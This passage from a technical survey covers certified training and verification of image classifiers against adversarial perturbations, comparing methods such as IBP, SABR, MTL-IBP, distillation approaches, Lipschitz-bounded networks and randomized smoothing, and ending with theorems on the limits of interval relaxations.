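Boxes gave better results than DeepPoly in every row with ordinary training, but DeepPoly was better in every row with smoothing. Smoothing made the results with boxes worse, so the noise does not improve training in general. These results support the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. At the larger ε on each dataset, however, ordinary training with boxes was still the best of the four combinations.

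The other method, RGS, averages the gradients at a few perturbed points. With two points, it only doubles the computation needed for training, and it is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. Its theoretical basis is weaker, because a gradient does not measure the height of a nearby jump in the loss. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not follow the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous.

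They used RGS on five-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached a certified accuracy of 54.9%. Ordinary DeepPoly training reached 53.2%, well above the 45.4% for boxes, so the paradox does not hold on every network. With ε = 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached only 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for boxes. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised that to 29.3%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations leave too many ReLUs unstable unless training restricts the network as strongly as box training does.

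DeepPoly was too computationally demanding for the seven-layer, 17-million-weight network that most recent work uses. Even plain IBP certified 56.0% at 2/255 on that network.

### What training with boxes does to a network

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, asked how boxes can become accurate enough to be useful. They define the tightness τ of a network as

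τ = width of the smallest box that contains the outputs / width of the box that IBP computes.

τ is a property of the network, unlike the tightness in the first table, which is a property of the relaxation. If τ is 1, boxes give the exact range of each output. If it is close to 0, they are almost useless. For a network without ReLUs, whose layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the exact radius is |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε and the box radius is |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes the absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation.

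The two-neuron example with an adjustable weight w computes a = x₁ + w·x₂ and b = x₁ − w·x₂. Without the ReLUs, y = a + b = 2x₁, which has radius 2 when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The box radius is 2 + 2w for positive w, so τ = 1/(1 + w). Lowering w from 1 to 0.25 raises τ from 0.5 to 0.8.

The input x₂ reaches y by two paths, through a with weight w and through b with weight −w. The two contributions cancel, but IBP does not capture this. In a two-layer linear network, IBP bounds are exact for every input box only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. If a network that meets this condition has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its combined matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. Mao and colleagues see this loss of freedom as a reason why IBP training reduces clean accuracy so much.

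Shrinking all the weights does not make boxes tighter in this sense. Halving every weight in a linear network reduces both widths by the same factor, so τ does not change.

τ is very low at random starting weights. In a two-layer linear network, it falls with the square root of the width and is about 0.056 at 500 hidden neurons. In deeper networks, it falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and under further restrictive assumptions, a small gradient step on the extra loss that IBP adds for the perturbation never lowers τ.

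For ReLU networks, they measured τ around individual inputs, where the pattern of active neurons stays fixed and the network is locally linear. They compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, taking the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty on loose boxes.

| Training | Clean, ε = 2/255 | τ | Certified | Clean, ε = 8/255 | τ | Certified |
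|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as τ rises. For certified accuracy, the best τ depends on ε. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy even though its boxes were about 30 times too wide, so IBP had restricted its network far more than necessary. At ε = 8/255, the two methods with nearly exact boxes had the highest certified accuracy.

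The analysis also suggested making networks wider instead of deeper, since depth reduces τ much faster. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images certified with boxes peaked at seven layers. Doubling the width of the seven-layer network raised the certified accuracy of IBP-R on CIFAR-10 from 60.9% to 62.0% at 2/255. At 8/255, the certified accuracy of IBP fell from 34.2% to 34.0%, although they write that extra width helped in all settings.

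### Losses that are no longer upper bounds

If full boxes restrict a network too much, one can train on a less pessimistic estimate and use a verifier after training to get the guarantee. COLT did this with zonotopes, and several later methods do it with boxes.

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues at the SRI Lab introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), propagates only a small part of the perturbation region:

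1. An attack looks for a point x′ where the network does badly, staying far enough from the edge of the region for a small box to fit around it.
2. IBP propagates a box of radius λε around x′, with λ between 0 and 1, and computes a lower bound mⱼ(x′, λε) on the correct class's lead over each other class j.
3. The loss is log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ(x′, λε))).

SABR reduces to IBP when λ = 1 and to adversarial training when λ = 0. It can also shrink the intervals before each ReLU by a constant factor.

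In the original two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the true maximum is 2 and the box bound is 4. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the attack finds the point (0.8, 0). The small box then covers x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. Each ReLU outputs at most 1.2, so the estimate is 2.4, much closer to the true maximum. If the attack instead starts at (−0.8, 0), both ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at that point. The estimate is then 0, which is below the true maximum, so SABR's loss is not a guaranteed bound.

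The SABR paper claims to improve on all existing certified training methods on all the common benchmarks, except that SortNet, a different kind of architecture, did better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues later tested SABR and IBP on the seven-layer network. At ε = 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 67.9% and 55.9% for IBP. At 8/255, SABR raised clean accuracy from 47.4% to 50.8%, but certified accuracy stayed at about 34%. They also found that τ depends mainly on the size of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself, so a small λ restricts the network less.

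TAPS, another SRI Lab method from 2023, splits the network into early layers and later layers g. IBP propagates the whole perturbation region through the early layers and encloses their outputs in a box B. An attack then searches B for the point that is worst for the later layers. In its basic form, the loss is

the largest L(g(z), k) that the attack finds for z in B,

where k is the correct class. As with COLT, the errors of the enclosure and the attack partly offset each other. The attack changes little if only the output layer is left to it. In the two-neuron network, B lets each ReLU output up to 2, and the attack finds y = 4, the same value as boxes. At least one ReLU layer has to follow B for the result to differ.

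STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box. In tests by Mao and colleagues, using the attack for more ReLU layers lowered τ and raised both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, is simpler. It computes an ordinary adversarial loss and an ordinary IBP loss and mixes them with a weight α:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.

Their closely related CC-IBP mixes the leads over the other classes before it computes the loss:

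m = (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP, L_CC = log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)).

In the previous section's two-class example, the adversarial loss was 0.31 and the certified loss was 1.31. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP mixes these two losses to get 0.41. CC-IBP mixes the two leads, 1 and −1, to get a lead of 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.37.

De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive. An expressive loss equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and increases continuously in between. Developers can therefore adjust α to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for easier verification. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), this flexibility was crucial for performance.

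A low loss no longer proves that an image is robust, so all these methods, like COLT, depend on a strong verifier after training. Boxes are often too loose to prove robustness. At 2/255, SABR's boxes in the four-layer comparison were more than five times too wide. Developers therefore certify the finished networks with complete verifiers such as MN-BaB or OVAL. The soundness of the certificates depends on the verifier, not on the training loss.

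### How much of the gain survives equal tuning?

As with verifiers, developers may tune their own training method more carefully than its rivals. In 2024, Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBench, a library that puts the main certified training methods into one framework and tunes each of them systematically. For the seven-layer network, Balauca and colleagues compare the following results:

| Dataset | ε | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | Mixed method | Clean | Certified |
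|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 98.3% | TAPS | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 63.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.8% | 19.8% | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% |

On photographs with a small ε, the newer methods kept a large advantage in both standard and certified accuracy. The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where Balauca and colleagues report that MTL-IBP improved on well-tuned IBP by only 0.13%. This fits the measurements of τ, since at 8/255 a network seems to need nearly exact boxes anyway.

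Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that CTBench still picked a single setting for each method, often one that favoured certified accuracy but markedly reduced clean accuracy. Such comparisons can be ambiguous. In Mao and colleagues' tests of wider networks, for example, IBP-R had 80.5% clean and 62.0% certified accuracy, while SABR had 79.9% and 63.3%, so neither was better on both measures.

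Kaulen and his co-authors instead compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front contains the combinations of settings for which no other combination improves one accuracy without reducing the other. To find it, they used an optimiser to search over the learning rate, warm-up, training ε, attack strength, loss weights and other settings. Complete verification of every candidate would have taken too long, so the search used a faster, incomplete verifier.

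For most methods, the search found settings that beat the published ones in both clean and certified accuracy, which suggests that earlier papers had tuned them poorly. After tuning every method this way, Kaulen and colleagues found much less recent progress than the literature had claimed, especially at larger ε. SABR was generally best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy mattered more.

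### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation, training a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. The aim is to pass on some of the teacher's higher clean accuracy.

De Palma's CC-Dist compares the two networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the unperturbed image. For the student, CC-Dist takes the feature's value under attack and its lower and upper box bounds, and mixes them as in CC-IBP:

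lowᵢ = (1 − α) · attackedᵢ + α · lower boundᵢ, highᵢ = (1 − α) · attackedᵢ + α · upper boundᵢ.

It then adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that is proportional to

Σ max((lowᵢ − tᵢ)², (highᵢ − tᵢ)²), summed over all features.

The penalty applies only to the attacked image when α = 0, while at α = 1 it limits how far the student's features can move from the teacher's anywhere in the perturbation region. De Palma reports that the students had significantly higher certified accuracy than their teachers, and that distillation improved several certified training methods. Distillation worked only if the teacher was empirically robust.

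Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · L_IBP,

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term has the same effect on the student's weights as adversarial training with soft labels. Instead of learning that a picture is simply a cat, the student might learn that it is 80% cat and 20% dog. The teacher has no influence on the IBP term.

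Melis and colleagues report that using probabilities instead of features raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points in a common test set-up. They developed one of the methods compared, and Kaulen and colleagues found poor tuning in earlier work, so there is reason to wait for an independent comparison.

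## How large is the gap between certified and empirical robustness, and why does it persist?

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, adversarially trained networks reach 71% empirical robust accuracy, while the best certified accuracy without extra training data is about 40%. Most of this gap comes from differences in architecture and training data. With the same architecture and data, the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points on the benchmarks below.

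### The newest results

The table compares certified networks with adversarially trained ones. AD-CERT and CC-Dist are the 2026 distillation methods of Melis and colleagues and De Palma. Both methods and the adversarially trained networks marked "7 layers" use the seven-layer network with about 17 million weights and no extra training images. The "7 layers" networks were CC-Dist's teachers. Empirical robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack.

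| Benchmark | Network | Clean | Empirical robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| | Adversarial, 7 layers | 88.2% | 73.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| | SortNet (2022) | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| | Adversarial, 7 layers | 78.2% | 41.6% | – |
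| | Adversarial, WRN-70-16 (2023) | – | 71.1% | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 32.3% | 27.9% |
| | Adversarial, 7 layers | 47.2% | 34.2% | – |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.2% | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| | Adversarial, 7 layers | 40.3% | 25.3% | – |

The figure for WRN-70-16 comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and excludes defences that only make gradient-based attacks fail. CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf* copied the figure in April 2026, and the leaderboard may have newer entries. WRN-70-16 is a residual network with 70 layers and about 270 million weights, and it was also trained on tens of millions of generated images.

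At 8/255, this network classifies more images correctly under attack than CC-Dist does without one. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could not raise CC-Dist's certified accuracy above 55%.

Small differences in the table mean little. Over six training runs at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points. De Palma also tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so the results may be slightly too high.

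### Three parts of the gap

De Palma tested CC-Dist and its teachers with the same attack, which makes it possible to split the gap into parts. The next table shows the differences in percentage points:

| Part of the gap | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier slack: CC-Dist under attack minus CC-Dist certified | 6.1 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
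| Certified training: teacher under attack minus CC-Dist under attack | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Architecture and data: WRN-70-16 under attack minus teacher under attack | – | 29.5 | – | – |

The first row counts the undecided images, which withstand AutoAttack but have not been proven robust. A better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most this amount, which is close to zero at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

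Verifiers do far worse on adversarially trained networks. De Palma ran branch and bound on the teachers, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Because this took so much computation, he used only the first 500 test images:

| Benchmark | Teacher: certified | CC-Dist: certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.4% | 32.6% |
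| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

The last two rows differ a lot from CC-Dist's results on the full test sets, so a sample of 500 images is not always representative. But the contrast on CIFAR-10 is too large to come from sampling error. At 2/255, the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. It may well be close to 73%, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

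Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 0% for all their teachers, including the one for TinyImageNet, but they tried only ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that could certify 17.4% of the images would still fail on all of ten random ones about 15% of the time, so their result does not contradict De Palma's.

**Certified training.** The second row compares two networks with the same architecture under the same attack, so the verifier doesn't affect the comparison. CC-Dist is less robust than its teacher on all four benchmarks, but its empirical robust accuracy drops much less than its clean accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy falls by 23 points and empirical robust accuracy by less than 5. Distillation already reduces the drop in robustness. At 2/255, the same training without a teacher averaged 69.0% empirical robust accuracy, about four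 points below CC-Dist's teacher.

Melis and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint by training AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight values of α, the weight of the IBP loss, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean and empirical robust accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply. A strong IBP loss therefore makes the network less robust, but when the loss is too weak, the verifier can prove much less of the network's robustness.

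On MNIST with ε = 0.3, however, the AD-CERT network withstood AutoAttack on 94.6% of the test images, compared with 93.8% for its teacher.

**Architecture and data.** The third row covers every difference between the seven-layer teacher and WRN-70-16. Other RobustBench entries help separate these factors. A PreActResNet-18 from 2021, trained with 100 million generated images, reached 58.5%, 17 points more than the seven-layer teacher. It has only about 11 million weights, so the improvement must come from the data, network design and training procedure. A WRN-70-16 from the same work reached 66.1%, which suggests the larger network added seven to eight points. Two years later, better generated images raised the WRN-70-16 result to 70.7%.

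Certified training on ReLU networks has so far gained much less from larger architectures. De Palma used CC-Dist at 2/255 to train a PreActResNet-18, which reached 74.0% clean accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the seven-layer network. CROWN certified 53.6% of the images, but the PreActResNet-18's certified accuracy could be higher, because De Palma's branch-and-bound verifier did not support this architecture.

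A larger teacher did not help either. On TinyImageNet, the larger teacher, a PreActResNet-18, withstood a 40-step attack on 40.0% of the images, compared with 36.1% for the seven-layer teacher. But the larger teacher's student had a certified accuracy of 26.1%, compared with 27.4% for the smaller teacher's student. This was only a preliminary test, because the larger teacher had trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 100.

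The sizes of the three parts depend on the order of the comparison. Nearly the whole gap would be attributed to the verifier if the comparison started from the adversarially trained teacher at 2/255 and left its weights unchanged. Certified training removes most of this gap but lowers robustness somewhat and clean accuracy a lot. Developers can relax the training to recover accuracy, but verification then takes longer. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on all CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 takes 30 hours on one GPU, compared with 20 hours for the same method without distillation.

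The gap persists mainly because the changes that have helped adversarial training most, such as larger and deeper networks, also make verification harder.

### Which side has moved since 2018?

The next table follows the best results mentioned so far for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. The last column shows RobustBench entries.

| Year | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Empirical robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
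| 2018 | 53.9% | 32.0% | – |
| 2019 | 54.0% | 33.1% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 60.5% | 35.0% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 63.8% | 35.3% | 71.1% |
| 2026 | 65.1% | 35.8% | – |

At 8/255, the gap grew from 26 points in 2019 to 36 in 2023, because empirical robustness improved by almost 12 points and certified robustness by only about two. The 2019 entry already used extra unlabelled photographs, and later work added generated images and larger networks.

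Certified accuracy rose much more at 2/255 than at 8/255, mainly because developers began to mix attacks into the training loss, which helped very little at the larger radius.

Certified accuracy on harder datasets started very low. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it rose from 6.1% in 2018 to 14.0% in 2026.

### ℓ∞-distance networks

Some networks don't need a verifier that follows every neuron, because their design limits how fast the output can change. An ℓ∞-distance network replaces the weighted sum and the ReLU with a distance. A neuron with inputs x, weights w and a constant b computes

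‖x − w‖∞ + b,

which is the largest difference between an input and its weight, plus b. With inputs 0.2 and 0.9, weights 0.5 and 0.3 and b = 0, the differences are 0.3 and 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.6. If each input moves by at most 0.03, the output stays between 0.57 and 0.63.

In every layer, no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. A perturbation of at most ε therefore changes each class score by at most ε, and the correct class's lead over another class can shrink by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a lead of more than 0.063 over every other class certifies that the prediction is robust, and computing this lead takes a single pass through the network.

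SortNet generalises this neuron. It sorts the differences by size and takes a weighted sum in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Putting the whole weight on the largest difference gives the original neuron.

SortNet reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT, and De Palma notes that generated training images can raise it further. He suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this ε. SortNet does worse at small ε, with 56.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet, so it is not better in general.

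### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Other designs limit the change in Euclidean distance, or ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K·d. If f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, the answer cannot change within a distance of

|f(x)| / K.

With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest one over all the wrong classes.

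It is hard to find a small valid Lipschitz constant K. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but usually one that is far too large. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer's constant is 2, so the product is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

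This problem disappears with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or mirror a vector without changing its length. Every layer then has the constant 1, and so does the product. Earlier networks forced their matrices to be orthogonal with formulas that take a lot of computation, which kept most of them small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made this cheaper by updating an orthogonal matrix X through a small rotation:

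X becomes X·exp(A), with exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, and A is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Training steps in large networks are small, so the first few terms are usually enough. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

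Hu and colleagues also had to replace convolutions. They proved that a filter applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

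These networks benefit from size, but on CIFAR-10 only together with more data. The radius in the last column is 108/255 in ℓ2 distance:

| Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network overfitted and lost certified accuracy. Training with them raised certified accuracy by almost 12 points on the same architecture. A lack of data can therefore limit certified networks too.

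Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with up to two billion weights on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network with 51 million weights. The lead was smaller at a radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt reached 41.2% and BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million weights, reached 40.7% when trained with generated images and 37.6% without them.

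### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing its layers. Cohen and colleagues made it practical for ImageNet in 2019. To classify an image, the method adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on the result, and repeats this many times. It returns the class the network predicts most often.

The certificate depends on how clear the vote is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Cullen and colleagues give the certified ℓ2 radius as

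r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Raising p₁ to 0.99 and lowering p₂ to 0.01 increases it to 1.16.

The method estimates these probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, the radius is about 1.9. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

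Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate is unacceptable in security-critical applications, and that the computation required has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing works with almost any architecture and that the noisy copies of the input can be processed in parallel. But the certificate covers the vote over these copies, not a single run of the original network.

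Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can use large pretrained models. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Recent work tries to reduce the computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than such diffusion pipelines, although the pipelines still certify more on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 certificates computed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer.

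| Route | Guarantee | Norm | Work per image | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with branch and bound (CC-Dist) | Deterministic | ℓ∞ | Up to 10 minutes | 14.0% at 1/255 (64 × 64 pixels) |
| SortNet | Deterministic | ℓ∞ | One pass | 9.5% at 1/255 (64 × 64 pixels) |
| LipNeXt | Deterministic | ℓ2 | One pass | 41.2% at 36/255, 22.4% at 1 |
| Randomized smoothing with a diffusion model | Probabilistic | ℓ2 | Thousands of passes | 71% at 0.5 |

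### Why results for different norms cannot be ranked together

The last column of this table is not a ranking, because an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball contain different images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every value changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

√3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 tests of LipNeXt, 108/255 ≈ 0.42. But that ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change by 0.42, while the ℓ∞ ball allows only 0.03. Neither region contains the other, so a network could be robust in either one and not in the other.

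A certificate for one norm implies a weaker one for the other. An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√3072, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 also holds for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1.95/255. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 92.7%, compared with 79.2% for AD-CERT, but it has 30 times as many weights and used generated images. The converted figure is only a lower bound, since the ℓ2 certificate covers many images outside the ℓ∞ ball.

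Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius gives much smaller values for larger images. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255.

The contrast is greatest for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes of all the values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports a certified accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with AD-CERT's 35.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. But the ℓ1 radius limits the total change to 3, or about 0.25/255 per value if spread evenly over the image, while the ℓ∞ radius allows a total change of up to about 96.

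## Is there a proof that such relaxations cannot close the gap?

Nobody has proved this for a fixed perturbation radius and networks of unlimited size. The SRI Lab has proved both positive and negative theorems about convex relaxations, but the negative ones mostly rule out exact bounds, and certification only needs bounds with a small enough error.

### Boxes can be nearly exact

The lab's first theorem was positive. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, considered any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any allowed error δ > 0. They proved that some ReLU network n approximates f in such a way that, for every input box B in the set,

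[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ (the interval that boxes compute for n on B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where [l, u] is the true range of f on B. The classical universal approximation theorem is the special case where B is a single point.

The choice of network matters because boxes can give much tighter bounds for one network than for another that computes the same function. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute the function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and then stays at 0. For x between 0 and 2, boxes give [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second.

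The proof builds a suitable network in three steps:

1. Cut f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. For each slice, add up "bumps", small networks that output 1 on a block of the grid where f is above the slice and fall to 0 just outside it.
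3. Clip each sum at 1 with the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − s), so that boxes never give a slice more than its full height.

For a given input box, the slices well below the minimum of f are full and those well above the maximum are empty, and boxes capture both exactly. Each slice in between ranges from empty to full over that box. Boxes can be wrong on only about two slices at each end, and each of these adds an error of at most δ/2.

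A trained network is a continuous function, so the theorem applies to it. Baader and colleagues conclude that a second network exists that is just as accurate, and that boxes can certify it as well as a complete verifier can certify the first, up to the error δ. If training doesn't find this second network, the architecture was too small or the optimizer failed.

But the second network could be too large to build. A grid with just two positions for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image already has about 10⁹²⁵ points. The theorem also gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find the right weights. Baader and colleagues left both questions open.

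*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions. Its construction also grows exponentially, and the paper proved that, under a standard assumption, no efficient construction exists in general. If there were a quick way to rewrite any network so that boxes were nearly exact on it, a single box analysis of the new network would give the range of the old one to within δ. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, the paper showed that finding the range this accurately is harder than any NP-complete problem if δ is below ½. At δ = ½ the task is trivial, because guessing ½ for both ends of the range is never off by more than ½.

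This is a worst-case result about rewriting arbitrary networks. It does not rule out finding a certifiable network for a particular task, since training does not have to start from a network that is robust but hard to verify.

### Three points that defeat boxes

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a dataset of three points that boxes cannot fully certify on any feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size. The network's output should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so their perturbation regions do not touch when ε is below 1. Even so, no single network lets boxes prove all three labels for every ε below 1.

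The simplest candidate is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. It classifies all three regions correctly for every ε below 1. Around x = 0, however, each ReLU ranges over [0, ε], so boxes give [1 − 2ε, 1] and the proof fails from ε = ½. A steeper network does better. For any c between 0 and 1, let

f(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c)) / (1 − c).

Boxes now certify the middle point for every ε below (1 + c)/2, and the outer points for every ε below 1. The limit for the middle point is 0.95 when c = 0.9 and 0.995 when c = 0.99. Every radius below 1 can therefore be certified for some network, but no single value of c works for all of them. The weights also grow, from 10 at c = 0.9 to 100 at c = 0.99.

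To prove this for all ReLU networks, Mirman and colleagues first note that the output must change sign at −1 and 1, so by continuity it is 0 at both points. They then show that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the interval computed for some smaller box strictly between them contains that output. Here, the computed interval therefore contains 0 for some ε below 1, so boxes cannot prove that the output is positive.

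The loss of precision comes from addition. In the network for 1 − |x|, the two ReLUs output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and both pairs sum to 1. Their midpoint, (½, ½), also sums to 1. No input produces this pair, but the box for ε = ½ contains it. The full proof follows such points backwards through the network, one operation at a time.

The argument relies on the activation function never decreasing. If a network used |x| as its activation, boxes would give exactly [1 − ε, 1] for 1 − |x|. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

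They also proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer, which holds at a fixed radius. The data are points spaced 2 apart on a line, where the network must output −1 and 1 in turn. For a radius α of at most 1, boxes cannot certify any such network on

⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For α = ½, nine points are enough. A ReLU that has switched on stays on from there to the end of the line, so the network must keep cancelling old slopes with new ones. Boxes add the sizes of these slopes instead, and their error builds up towards the ends.

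There is always a one-hidden-layer network that is actually robust on these points, so the limit comes from the box relaxation. Deeper networks can avoid this limit by clipping, as in the universal approximation proof.

### What single-neuron relaxations can bound exactly

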